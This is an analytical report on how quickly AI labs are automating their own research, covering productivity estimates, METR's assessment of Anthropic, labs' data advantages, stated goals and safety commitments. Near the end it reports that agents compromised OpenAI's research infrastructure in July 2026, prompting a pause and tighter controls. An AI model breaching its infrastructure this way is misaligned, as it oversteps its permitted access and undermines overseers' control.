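OpenAI sorted its agents' output by Epoch's list of research tasks. Every category grew between January and August, including technical help and monitoring training runs, but high-level planning was still a minimal share. Planning might be a small share of the text even if agents did all of it, because a program can take thousands of lines while a decision to drop a project takes one sentence. The small share is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that people make the plans.

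Better evidence is that people had to step in during more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours. Success rates rose between January and July for tasks of several lengths, according to an AI classifier. But OpenAI left out tasks with uncertain outcomes, which probably include much of the open-ended research.

Researchers also ask one another for help less often. Posts to one of OpenAI's main technical support channels have declined, and one team has stopped holding its help sessions because agents are good at troubleshooting. This evidence is indirect, but it is based on what researchers did rather than how productive they felt.

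### From eight times the code to a faster lab

Suppose a researcher spends four hours of an eight-hour day coding and four hours thinking, reading and talking to colleagues. If an agent makes the coding eight times as fast, it takes half an hour, and the same day's work takes 4.5 hours. The researcher is then 8/4.5, or about 1.8, times as fast. In general,

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − β) + β/g)

where β is the share of time that went on coding and g is how much faster coding has become. With β at one half, the speed-up can never exceed 2, even if coding takes no time at all. This limit is known as Amdahl's law.

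However, a researcher who does the same mix of work 1.8 times as fast would produce only 1.8 times as much code, while Anthropic's engineers produce eight times as much. Either they now use more code for each piece of research, or much of the extra code is of little use.

Kwa models the case in which the extra code is useful, with a standard formula from economics:

research output = code^β × other work^(1 − β)

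If β is 0.5 and other work stays the same, eight times the code gives 8^0.5, or 2.83, times the research. Each doubling of code increases research by about 41%. The 2.83 is higher than 1.8 because the formula lets code replace some of the other work. A researcher might, for instance, build and test three versions of an idea instead of spending a day working out which is best.

How well code can replace other work barely changes the answer, as long as researchers divide their time sensibly. The table gives three cases that would each produce eight times as much code.

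| How well code replaces other work | Speed-up of coding | Time now spent coding | Gain in research output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poorly | 23.3 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| Moderately | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| Well | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |

If extra code were not very useful, researchers would spend less time writing it. Coding would then have to be extremely fast to explain the eightfold rise, which would free a lot of time for other work.

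The result is much more sensitive to β, the share of their time researchers used to spend coding. Kwa sets it at one half because people he asked found that reasonable. The same formula gives a gain of 1.9 times if the share was 30%, and 4.3 times if it was 70%.

Kwa also considers reasons the new code may be worth less than the old. Agents may write more lines to do the same thing. In a 2025 trial by METR, developers added roughly 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI, though the sample was small. Correcting for this would leave 4.4 times as much code and a gain of about 2.1. Researchers may also write code because it has become fun, or use agents for things they barely need. At METR, people have had agents redo a project's whole statistical analysis for a single sanity check.

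On the other hand, the model assumes that AI helps only with code. If AI also made other work 1.3 times as productive, the gain would rise from 2.83 to 3.22. Kwa's final estimate is about 2.5, but others at METR disagree with his assumptions and conclusion. One reader who replied to Kwa described testing more product ideas more quickly but finding good ones about as often as before. If that is common in AI research, 2.5 is too high.

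A lab also doesn't speed up as much as its researchers do, because experiments need chips. Kwa cites a rough formula from AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, in which the pace of research depends on labour to the power 0.55 and computing capacity to the power 0.45. With the same chips, 2.83 times the labour makes research 1.77 times as fast, and doubling the pace would take about 3.5 times the labour. The eightfold rise in code is therefore compatible with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI was "well short of" doubling the company's progress.

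### How far to trust people's own estimates

In March 2026, Anthropic polled 130 members of its research teams. The median respondent said Claude Mythos Preview let them produce about four times as much as they could without AI. The company thinks the true gain was somewhat smaller. By Greenblatt's formula, four times the labour would make research about 2.1 times as fast, which is hard to reconcile with a speedup "well short of" a doubling.

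Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* describes a real fourfold gain as very unlikely. AI would have to be as useful as giving every technical employee four hours for each hour that passes, including time for thinking and meetings. *My picture of the present in AI*, written shortly before Anthropic announced Mythos, put the speed-up of research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic at about 1.6 times, which is also an informed guess.

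A randomised trial that METR ran in 2025 provides evidence that people misjudge how much AI speeds them up. In the trial, 16 experienced developers worked on their own open-source projects, and METR randomly decided which tasks they could use AI for. Tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers believed it had made them about 20% faster. The tools date from early 2025, before most of the growth in Anthropic's figures, so the slowdown is a poor guide to how today's agents affect speed. But the developers were wrong even about whether AI sped them up, so people may still overestimate their gains now.

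METR couldn't properly repeat the experiment. In February, METR (2026) reported that many more developers were declining to take part because they didn't want to work without AI. The developers who gain most from AI are probably the most likely to refuse, so the trial would understate the speed-up. METR had also cut participants' pay from $150 to $50 an hour, and it couldn't reliably time people who ran several agents at once. It thinks AI probably speeds developers up more than it did a year earlier, but has only very weak evidence of how much.

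METR also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value, depending on how METR phrased the question. METR explains that doing tasks faster is different from producing more value. For example, a researcher might use AI to build an interactive chart in an hour instead of a week, even though the project hardly needs one.

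Even those lower figures may be too high. METR's staff, who know about the 2025 trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. Seven respondents claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. METR could find public work by two of the seven and is confident that both overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and they may be unusually keen on AI.

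If the Anthropic poll mostly measured speed, and speed and value have the same ratio as in METR's survey, then a fourfold gain in speed corresponds to a 1.9- to 2.7-fold gain in value, approximately. Kwa's figure of 2.5 falls within this range. Neither estimate is reliable, but they come from different data, and both are well below what the staff reported.

High estimates help a company sell coding agents, while low ones help it argue that its models can't yet automate research dangerously. Anthropic used a staff survey to make that argument in a February 2026 risk report. METR (2026) agreed that the risk was very low but criticised the survey for its small sample and its framing, and for counting a missing answer as a "no".

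### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Code, agent hours and staff surveys mostly measure the inputs to research. METR (2026) pointed out in July that one can also measure the output by tracking how quickly a lab's models improve. This evidence arrives late, because a model has to exist before anyone can test it. Faster improvement may also come from more chips or staff.

METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people at Anthropic between 12 August and 29 October 2026, which gave it an unusually close look at the company. METR interviewed about fifteen employees and reviewed data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but did not pay it. METR saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, but *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*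 (Brinsa, 2026) reports that it neither requested nor received access to the models themselves.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. The judgement was not unanimous, and METR would not have been surprised by a speedup near 1.3 times or 3 times.

The public part of the evidence is an index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR compared how fast Anthropic's models improved on this index before and after October 2025. It dated unreleased models from the day most employees got access to them. Mowshowitz (2026) argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that data from public models alone could still be explained as a single jump when Mythos appeared, so the unreleased models matter to the result.

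| Analysis | New pace compared with the old |
|---|---|
| METR's main estimate | 1.9 times |
| 95% interval for that estimate | 1.5 to 2.8 times |
| Other reasonable assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

The 95% interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Brinsa reports that the estimate also depends on what METR assumes about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks, and that most alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. Anthropic's progress may have been unusually slow before late 2025, which would make the later rise look larger. So the index alone is decent evidence that progress sped up, but not that the rate of progress doubled.

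### How much of the speed-up comes from AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the speed-up. It thinks factors other than AI played a large part in late 2025, but its subjective estimate is that AI accounted for roughly 80% of the speed-up by October 2026. Anthropic's staff disagreed about the cause. One researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each took a day or two to code, and that they now try far more ideas. Another thought hiring was probably the biggest factor.

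The 80% is AI's share of the increase in pace, not of all progress. If Anthropic now makes two years' worth of its old progress in a year, AI accounts for 0.8 of the extra year. Without AI, the company would progress at 1.2 times its old pace, so AI makes it about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise be. That multiple would be about 1.2 if the overall pace were 1.3 times the old one, and about 2.1 if the overall pace were 3 times the old one.

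Most of this comes from AI helping people. Bot Mutiny reports METR's finding that AI can't yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though researchers saw early signs that it might soon. A lab can therefore speed up a great deal before agents can replace its researchers.

Estimates of how much faster the researchers themselves work differ widely. In informal polls in October, where staff voted with emoji, the average answer was about 12 times. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, arrives at about 10 by working backwards from METR's result. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was not on the project, reasons as follows:

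1. Models improve through better algorithms and through more training compute. If the extra progress comes only from algorithms, algorithms have to improve more than twice as fast, perhaps 2 to 3 times.
2. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and the number of chips stays the same, labour has to rise by the square of that, to 4 to 9 times.
3. Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so keeping up the new pace takes still more labour, perhaps 10 times.

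Under Greenblatt's formula, the same doubling takes only 3.5 times the labour. The difference comes entirely from assumptions about how research works, so the agreement between Cotra's figure and the emoji polls is not strong evidence for either.

METR's result weakens one objection to expecting AI research to be automated early. Erdil and Barnett doubted that more AI labour would speed up research much, because chips limit the number of experiments. Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that a roughly twofold speed-up from labour rules out the strongest versions of this view. Chips could still become the main limit later. The argument also depends on METR being right that most of the speed-up came from AI.

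### The evidence that Anthropic withheld

That is hard for outsiders to check. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers speed up. The redacted material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of possible bottlenecks. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divides its computing power between capabilities and safety. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to verify.

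Readers can examine the benchmark index, but they have to rely on METR for the narrower estimate and for AI's 80% share. There is some reason to trust METR, which has criticised Anthropic before and did so again on the same day. In August, Anthropic reported publicly that AI was speeding up its research, but not yet by a factor of 2. The private version of that report put the central estimate just below 2, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that Anthropic's July models had plausibly already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

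Still, METR depends on labs for this kind of access, and has acknowledged that it could lose access in future if it criticises redactions. One team member had also declined a job offer from Anthropic. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

### Comparing AI research with other work

Anthropic and OpenAI have handed AI a large part of their coding and a growing part of their experimental work. None of these records include how much work accountants, lawyers or chemists have handed over, so they don't show whether AI research is ahead of other work.

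Anthropic's 80% figure covers the company's whole codebase, including its website and other products, not just AI research. A bank whose programmers used the same agents might report a similar share. So the figure is better evidence that AI is automating programming early than that it is automating AI research early.

The closest thing to a comparison between AI research and other work comes from OpenAI, which reports that its researchers' use of agents is growing faster than that of its other teams. This fits the expectation that research will be automated early, but researchers' use may be growing faster because it started lower, and OpenAI doesn't publish the levels. Its other teams are also a poor stand-in for people in the same occupations elsewhere, since people at an AI company probably adopt AI sooner.

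A fair comparison would apply the same measure to several occupations in the same month. An accounting firm, for example, could rate its tasks on Epoch's scale from 0 to 5, as Anthropic has done, and record how often people have to correct the agents. AI companies have more reason than other businesses to measure their own automation, and a translation agency could have automated a larger share of its work without publishing any figures. Until somebody makes this comparison, AI research may therefore look further ahead than it is.

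## Whether labs' knowledge and data give their own work a head start

Labs can turn records of their own work, such as old code changes, solved bugs and sessions with an agent, into tests and training tasks for the next model. The people who build that model also do the job themselves, so they see when the model fails and can judge its work. Both are reasons to expect AI to take over AI R&D before jobs that labs know only from outside. But labs also buy data on other jobs, and their own research produces fewer usable examples than one might expect.

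### Building a tool and using it every day

According to Toner and colleagues, researchers at frontier labs have two advantages in using AI. They know their own models well, so they can choose tasks that suit a model's strengths. And because AI R&D is the work they know best, they tend to develop and test new models with that work in mind.

Labs' knowledge of their models helps people delegate, but it matters less for full automation. A researcher who knows that an agent loses track of long experiments can give it short ones, and will get more useful work from it than an accountant with the same model. An agent doing the whole job would have to divide up the work itself.

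The second advantage is that labs' own staff use the tools they build. Anthropic's engineers used Claude Code before the company released it. In a passage from Anthropic that Toner and colleagues quote, new data scientists give Claude Code the whole codebase to learn how the company's data fits together. Security engineers use it to trace faults, which used to take 10 to 15 minutes of reading and now takes about a third as long. When Claude Code gets something wrong, these employees can tell the people who build it the same day.

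OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) documents a case of internal use changing a product. OpenAI's staff had access to Astra before the public did, and the company based its new system for monitoring customers' agents on the one it had used internally. However, this changed Astra's safeguards, not its research skills.

Labs see less of what happens at other companies than at their own. OpenAI offers some customers "zero data retention", which means it doesn't store their conversations. When an agent fails while working for one of these customers, OpenAI may find out only if the customer complains.

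Labs also need outsiders to judge work in other fields. An engineer can see that a training script is wrong, but probably can't tell whether a contract would hold up in court. OpenAI let the legal AI company Harvey test Astra early, and the launch page quotes Harvey's head of applied research praising how the model finds unsupported assumptions. Launch-page quotes are always positive, so this is poor evidence of how well Astra does legal work, but it does show that a lab can get specialists' opinions before release.

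### Turning old problems into tests

The simplest record to reuse is a code change. In March 2026, OpenAI described how it turned changes from a large internal codebase into a test called Monorepo-Bench:

1. OpenAI restores the code to its state before the change.
2. A person writes a description of what the change should do.
3. An agent edits the code, using a command line and Python.
4. A hidden test, also written by a person, checks the result.

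SWE-bench works the same way but uses public code. OpenAI's code is private, so other companies' models can't have seen the answers. The code's history already existed, but people still had to write the descriptions and the tests. By July, scores were so high that the evaluation had become much less useful.

OpenAI had less success with research problems. Its OpenAI-Proof Q&A contained 20 problems that had each delayed a major project by at least a day, such as an unexplained drop in performance. A model had to find the cause using the code and the files from the original runs. The best score was 8.33%, or fewer than two problems on average. OpenAI later found that some of the problems couldn't be solved under test conditions. It doesn't say why, but the saved files may not include everything the original team learned by running new experiments and asking colleagues.

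The replacement uses 41 real bugs from OpenAI's research experiments, which took experienced researchers hours or days to fix. It also includes tasks in which a model has to rediscover misbehaviour that OpenAI had found in its own experiments. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 78.05%, which corresponds to 32 of the 41 bugs. With so few bugs, that figure has a margin of error of about 13 percentage points. Still, few outsiders could have built this test, because they have neither the bugs nor the solutions.

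OpenAI has four other tests of whether its models can improve AI. Only one of them, in which agents write fast programs for OpenAI's own hardware, clearly depends on something private. The other three use small language models and public data science competitions, so a university could build similar tests. None of the five tests measures whether a model can choose a research programme.

A lab that trained a model on these test problems would spoil the tests, but it could build separate tasks in the same way and use them for reinforcement learning. Little public evidence shows how much labs do this with their own records. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 lists public and private datasets among the training data, and OpenAI lists information from outside partners. Neither description mentions the company's own code or its staff's sessions with agents.

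### What the records lack

| Record | What a lab can make from it | What is usually missing |
|---|---|---|
| Code change | A programming task with a hidden test | Changes that nobody finished |
| Solved bug | A diagnosis task with a known answer | What the team saw but didn't save |
| Experiment log | A task to predict the result | Why somebody ran the experiment |
| Session with an agent | A choice about what to do next | How the other options would have turned out |
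| Written discussion | Examples of how researchers reason | Whatever people settled by talking |

Failed ideas are a particular problem because a lab may have no record of many of them. Suppose a team considers 100 ideas, rejects 70 in conversation, runs experiments on 30 and adds 5 to the main training program. The code history contains the 5 successes, and the experiment logs contain the 25 ideas that were tested but not adopted. There may be no trace of the other 70. A model trained only on the code history would see very few bad ideas, so it would have little from which to learn to recognise them. The logs would help, but they may not show whether an idea failed because it was wrong or because of a bug.

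The number of examples also falls quickly as the work becomes more like research. Suppose a lab has 2,000 researchers, and each spends a day or more on one difficult bug every month, which makes 24,000 bugs a year. If one in twenty leaves a complete enough record to become a task, the lab gets 1,200 tasks a year. If the same researchers work in teams of ten and each team makes two big decisions about its direction a year, the lab gets only 400 examples of those decisions. At these invented rates, matching the 17,000 problems in the mathematics set in *DAPO* would take about 14 years for bug tasks and more than 42 years for decisions.

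Sessions with agents are far more plentiful. To compare how often Astra and an older model misbehaved, OpenAI ran a simulation using more than 54,000 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its coding agent. That is over 1,300 times the number of bugs in OpenAI's debugging test. Such sessions may also contain some of the reasoning that people used to keep in their heads, because a researcher has to tell the agent what to do and why its answer is wrong.

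Corrections are especially useful because a lab can turn them into tests. It can cut the session off just before the agent's mistake, restore the files to that point, and check whether a new model avoids the mistake when it continues. Anthropic used a similar method to build its test of 129 next-step choices, though in that test the researchers had made the mistakes. But corrections become rarer as agents improve, and this has already happened at Anthropic.

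Labs aren't the only ones producing sessions like these. Anthropic analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026, which must be far more people than it employs. It used a privacy-preserving method, so the analysis doesn't show that Anthropic can train on these sessions as freely as on its own staff's. Any company that uses agents could also keep the same kind of record.

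A lab that lacks real examples can also create new ones. An employee of a frontier lab told Toner and colleagues that he was using internal AI tools to generate around a thousand new environments for reinforcement learning, far more than he could have made himself. An environment is a practice task with its files, tools and checks. For instance, a lab could take a working training program, have a model insert a subtle bug, and reward agents for finding it.

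This makes a large archive less important, but somebody still has to know which bugs are realistic. Lab staff know this about their own work. A lab could insert errors into a set of accounts in much the same way, but it would need to pay accountants to say which errors people really make.

### Buying records of other jobs

Labs already pay people outside the company for such knowledge. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents*, which draws on a Wired report, reports that OpenAI asked contractors for real work from their past and current jobs, including both the original request and the finished work. The data company Handshake AI was also involved. Storyboard18 reports that the files could include spreadsheets, presentations, PDFs and code.

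A request and a finished piece of work are similar to the description and completed change that OpenAI used as the basis for each Monorepo-Bench task. The contractor can also explain what a good answer looks like. The main thing missing is an automatic check, since a program can't tell whether a presentation persuaded a client.

The other difference is that a lab doesn't need another company's permission to reuse its own experiment logs, while the work that contractors supply may belong to somebody else. OpenAI told contractors to remove confidential information and gave them a tool for this called "Superstar Scrubbing". Legal experts warned that this approach carries serious intellectual property risks because it relies on the contractors to recognise what is confidential.

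Many industries hold far more records than any lab. An insurer may have millions of past claims, along with what it paid and which decisions people appealed. A hospital group has records of patients' treatment and how they fared afterwards. These records are often better for training than a lab's records of research decisions, because they cover many similar cases with known outcomes. The holders may not be willing or allowed to share them, but they may be able to use them without sharing. Cognition improved an open model with its own training, and a large insurer could pay for something similar.

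The labs' attention to other professions seems to be having an effect. Anthropic tested Fable 5.1 on legal, health and office work, and lists professional knowledge work among the areas where the model improved most over its predecessor. In the same document, Anthropic judges that the model still falls well short of the company's own researchers and engineers. This doesn't show that AI is closer to replacing lawyers than researchers, because Anthropic didn't compare the model with its lawyers in the same way. But if labs' private knowledge gave research a very large head start, one might expect clearer signs of it by now.

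### Meta's attempt to record its own staff

A lab's employees can also supply data on work that isn't research. In April 2026, Meta began installing software on its US employees' computers to record mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and some screenshots in certain work apps and websites (Fortune, 2026). The company wanted to train agents in ordinary computer use. According to Business Standard's *Meta tried to turn employee activity into AI data. The plan backfired* (2026), Meta said in an internal announcement that models were already very good at research and coding but still had trouble with things like dropdown menus and keyboard shortcuts.

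Meta therefore wanted to use its private data to bring agents' general office skills up to the level of their coding, which is the opposite of giving research a head start. Platformer's *The week that Meta employees became training data* quotes Meta's technology chief, Andrew Bosworth, describing a future in which agents "primarily do the work" while employees direct and review them.

Employees couldn't opt out of the programme at first, and more than 1,800 signed a petition to scrap it. They worried that the software would capture passwords, immigration documents and credit card details, and some feared that Meta would use the data to replace them. Meta then let people pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time. On 22 June, *Meta is 'pausing' employee tracking program* (Washenko, 2026) reported that Meta had suspended the programme after an engineer discovered that the data, including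 private conversations, was accessible across the company. The programme was still suspended two months later, and Meta hasn't disclosed whether it ever trained a model on the data.

This is a partial counterexample to the claim in *AI development as the first fully-automated job* that people in AI accept the risk of automating themselves. It is only partial because Meta employs people in many occupations, and the petition's total doesn't show how many signers develop AI. AI researchers may also object less to a lab reusing their code than to software that records their screens. But a lab evidently can't count on having all its employees' data just because they work there.

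### Access, understanding or speed

Access to private records looks like the weakest part of the advantage. Labs can buy records of other jobs, and their own records contain the least about the decisions that are hardest to automate. OpenAI's staff work on post-training all the time, for example, yet OpenAI reported in July that its GPT-5.6 models couldn't reliably design and carry out a full post-training recipe and often fell back on a narrow set of strategies. Having records of that work wasn't enough, though OpenAI may not have trained the models on them.

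Understanding the work helps more, because a lab that understands it knows which tasks to train its models on and which results to distrust. A lab can hire lawyers or accountants to supply that understanding, but it can hardly hire experts in every small occupation. Even insiders have a limited understanding of research taste, since experienced researchers often disagree about which proposals are good.

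The ability to correct an agent's failures quickly is probably the hardest part of a head start to buy. If each round of fixes removed 5% of the remaining failures, about 7% of the original failures would remain after a year of weekly rounds, compared with 54% after a year of monthly rounds. The real gap would be smaller, because a monthly round can include more fixes.

Fast feedback helps most with the software around a model, such as its instructions and the tools it can use, because a team can change these in a day. Changing the model itself takes longer. OpenAI published system cards for GPT-5.4 in March 2026, GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, so a law firm's complaint that took three weeks to reach the lab could often still arrive in time for the next model.

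Correcting a mistake quickly also requires noticing it quickly. Lab staff can quickly notice when an agent crashes a training run or writes a program that is too slow. But if the agent recommends the wrong research direction, they may not find out for months, even though they work in the same building as the people who could fix it.

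## What frontier labs say they want, and what pulls the other way

A lab's knowledge of AI research helps it automate that research only if it works on doing so. OpenAI says it is trying to build an automated AI researcher and has set a target date. Anthropic and Google DeepMind discuss the same prospect less specifically, while Meta talks mostly about consumer products. All four also need revenue, and some have promised to slow down if the work becomes too dangerous.

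### Targets and forecasts

In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced targets of an "automated AI research intern" by September 2026 and a "true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. He added that "we may totally fail at this goal", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Sets 2026 Goal for AI Research Intern, Plans $1.4T Compute Push*.

OpenAI relied on its own measurements when it said in September 2026 that it had reached the first target. It also seems to have used an easier standard than its original one. MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, originally wanted the intern to handle whole packages of work and reliably propose follow-up experiments. The September 2026 definition requires only well-defined tasks under human direction, and doesn't mention proposing experiments. The earlier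 wording is a journalist's paraphrase, so the change may be smaller than it looks. But agents are still worse than researchers at choosing the next experiment, so leaving that out makes the target much easier.

Even if OpenAI meets the 2028 target, its research may not be fully automated. OpenAI says it wants the automated researcher to work under human supervision. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) describes a system that could set its own research questions and run experiments with less human input. OpenAI could build such a system and still have people choose the company's research programme.

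Anthropic has mostly made forecasts. In a 2023 investor pitch reported by TechCrunch, it said its models could begin to automate large parts of the economy, and that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up. By August 2026 Anthropic was saying that Claude could soon automate nearly all AI research and engineering, according to Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here* (2026). The difference between a forecast and a goal matters less here because Anthropic is building Claude itself.

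In May 2026, while still chief executive of Google DeepMind, Demis Hassabis said of AI systems that substantially speed up their own development, "All the leading labs are quite focused on that" (Axios, *DeepMind CEO*, 2026). So far he saw only "soft self-improvement", meaning coding agents that make engineers more productive. Hassabis has since handed day-to-day management to Koray Kavukcuoglu. The Decoder reports that Jeff Dean, one of Google's best-known researchers, is leaving the company to automate scientific research. That aim is broader than automating AI research, and it could succeed first in some other science.

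In August Jasjeet Sekhon, DeepMind's strategy chief, said that recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI with little human help, was becoming a key part of the case for investing in the industry. He also admitted that revenue from AI doesn't yet sustain the spending, as The Next Web's *A DeepMind exec finally said what the trillion-dollar AI spend is for* reports. Alphabet, DeepMind's parent company, had just spent $44.9 billion on capital projects in one quarter, and had spent more cash than it took in.

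A company that can't justify its data centres by current sales has an obvious incentive to talk about a bigger payoff later, which is a reason to discount what labs say. According to The Information, the term entered companies' public statements only in the weeks before Sekhon spoke, but researchers were already using it in early 2023. Their earlier use suggests that the goal is older than the need to justify the spending.

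Meta fits the pattern least well. In 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, wrote that the company had begun to see "glimpses of our AI systems improving themselves" (quoted in The Decoder's *Meta sees early signs of self-improving AI*). But in his 2026 essay *The Future is for Everyone*, he expects the greatest contribution of superintelligence to be "invention, not automation", and promises everyone a personal agent that helps with health, money and hobbies. In October, Meta (2026) again described its goal as "personal superintelligence for everyone".

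Meta uses agents on its own AI work. It builds coding tools partly for its own staff, and its agents test changes to the systems that rank posts on Facebook and Instagram. Paleka claims in *Slow takeoff for AI R&D, fast takeoff for everything else* that every serious AI lab wants to automate itself. That may therefore be true of Meta too, but Meta presents this automation as a way to make better products.

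### How a lead could grow

Paleka argues that this incentive is best understood at the level of the lab. A lab that makes its researchers faster gets the next improvement sooner, and can use it to speed them up again. Individual researchers only occasionally speed up their own later work by improving a model, because most of what they do serves other purposes.

Suppose two labs each need 12 months to build a new model, and each new model makes its own lab's research 25% faster. Lab A starts six months before lab B, and neither sells its models.

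| Model | Lab A finishes after | Lab B finishes after |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12.0 months | 18.0 months |
| Second | 21.6 months | 27.6 months |
| Third | 29.3 months | 35.3 months |
| Fourth | 35.4 months | 41.4 months |

Lab B stays exactly six months behind Lab A. When A finishes its first model, B is halfway through its own first, but by the time A finishes its fourth, B has just finished its third. A's lead has grown from half a model to a whole one because a lab now makes twice as much progress in six months.

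Now suppose A sells each model as soon as it is ready, and B's researchers use it. From month 12 both labs work at the same speed, so B stays half a model behind. B finishes its fourth model only two and a half months after A does. By selling its models, A has lost more than half of its lead in time.

The result depends on research staying equally hard. If each model took 25% more work than the one before, the faster research would only cancel out the extra work. Each model would take 12 months, and A's lead would stay at half a model even if A sold nothing. The lead would shrink if B hired people who know A's methods or worked out the same ideas independently.

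Anthropic's 2023 pitch relied on a lead of this kind, but some early evidence suggests that rivals can still catch up. In July 2026 Zuckerberg described the models Meta had released so far as early steps towards larger ones. By the end of September the company had launched Muse Wonder, which it calls its first frontier model. If that label is accurate, Meta reached the frontier after Anthropic had expected the leaders to be too far ahead to catch. But Meta planned to spend $130 billion to $145 billion on capital projects in 2026, so this doesn't show that a poorer company could have done the same.

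### Keeping a model or selling it

In August and September 2025, Field, Douglas and Krueger asked 25 researchers from frontier labs, universities and elsewhere what companies would do with a model that could contribute meaningfully to AI research (*AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, 2026). The table counts the interview transcripts in which each reason came up.

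| Reason | Favours | Transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping an advantage over competitors | Internal use | 12 |
| Limited computing power | Internal use | 10 |
| Preventing copying or misuse | Internal use | 6 |
| Need for revenue and investment | Release | 10 |
| Governments stepping in | Release | 7 |
| Business model and company culture | Release | 6 |
| Customers' knowledge of their own fields | Release | 4 |
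| Secrets getting out anyway | Release | 3 |

These are reasons for keeping or releasing a model, so they bear only indirectly on why labs want to automate research. One person could mention several reasons, so they shouldn't be counted as votes. The first author alone sorted the answers into categories, and only 25 of the 182 people invited took part. The interviews are best read as a list of considerations that people close to the work find plausible.

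A chip serving a customer can't also run an agent for the lab. One interviewee, who had worked at a frontier lab, suggested that $100,000 of computing might be worth $1 million in researchers' salaries. Taken literally, that estimate means a lab should serve customers only if they pay more than ten times what the computing costs. But the lab saves the $1 million only if it would otherwise have hired the researchers. If it wouldn't have, the agents' work is worth only as much as the extra research, which may be much less. The lab still has to find $100,000 for the computing.

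That is why the need for revenue pushes labs so strongly in the other direction. A startup founder told Field and colleagues that people overrate the chance of labs keeping models secret, because labs have to raise perhaps $20 billion a year and show investors growing sales. Even very rich companies face this pressure. Meta took in $60.8 billion in the second quarter of 2026 but had only $784 million of free cash flow, largely because it spent so much on data centres and chips.

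Sales can also pay for faster research. By Greenblatt's rough formula for the pace of research, lab A would need about 64% more chips for experiments to speed up its research by 25%. If selling a model pays for those chips, A keeps the same advantage in pace even if the model makes lab B 25% faster too. If B already has an equally good model, A loses customers by refusing to sell, without protecting its advantage.

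A lab can also avoid choosing between selling its best model and keeping it. One interviewee expected labs to train a large model, keep it for themselves, and use it to train cheaper models for sale. A lab would then earn money from most customers without giving competitors its best research tool.

The need for revenue holds back the automation of research decisions more than the automation of engineering, which gives labs a reason to automate engineering first. Coding agents sell well, and the lab's own engineers use them too, so training a better one helps with both revenue and automation. But few customers will pay for a model that is good at choosing experiments for the next big training run, and the most likely buyers are other labs.

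One of the less common reasons for labs to release their models also bears on which jobs are automated first. A frontier lab researcher pointed out that labs know far less about every other field than about AI, so they have an incentive to trade with the rest of the world instead of automating everything themselves. On this view, labs would directly automate only AI research, and for other jobs they would sell models to people who understand the work. Those customers could still automate their work quickly, so this doesn't establish that AI research would be automated first.

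### What labs do with their chips

Spending is harder to fake than a statement of goals. In Meta's *Second Quarter 2026 Results Conference Call* (2026), Zuckerberg said "a substantial amount" of the company's computing power goes towards training models so that Meta can be a leading lab. The rest goes to its existing apps, new consumer products, and services for businesses. Other companies had offered to buy computing power from Meta for much more than it had paid. Zuckerberg said it would be foolish to sell all of it for a short-term profit, because Meta could earn several times as much by using it to build AI.

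This shows that Meta gives up some income now to improve its models, but he gave no percentages. Training a model also isn't the same as automating research, since a company that wanted only to sell personal agents would spend heavily on training too. A better check would be to compare the share of its chips that a lab gives to agents doing its own research with the share serving customers, and to see how that split changes when chips are scarce.

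### Promises to slow down

Unlike most of the other counter-pressures, safety commitments apply specifically to AI research. Anthropic has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI progress, and said on 10 November 2026 that this threshold had been met. Frontier labs don't need a similar threshold for AI that does bookkeeping. If such commitments held labs back, they would delay the automation of AI research compared with other desk work.

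There is one well-documented case of a lab slowing down. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, and it shut down the system in which models practise tasks. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release while it tightened its controls. On 7 August, after early evidence that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, OpenAI allowed staff to run Astra only in more secure environments.

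In the following week, the chips assigned to models of Astra's class fell by 59.2% in the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed. The chips assigned to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the fall. These figures imply that the total fell by only a little over 2%. If Astra-class models had started with 100 chips, they lost about 59 and other models gained about 50. Since those 50 chips were a 17.2% rise, the other models must have started with about 293, so the total fell from 393 to 384.

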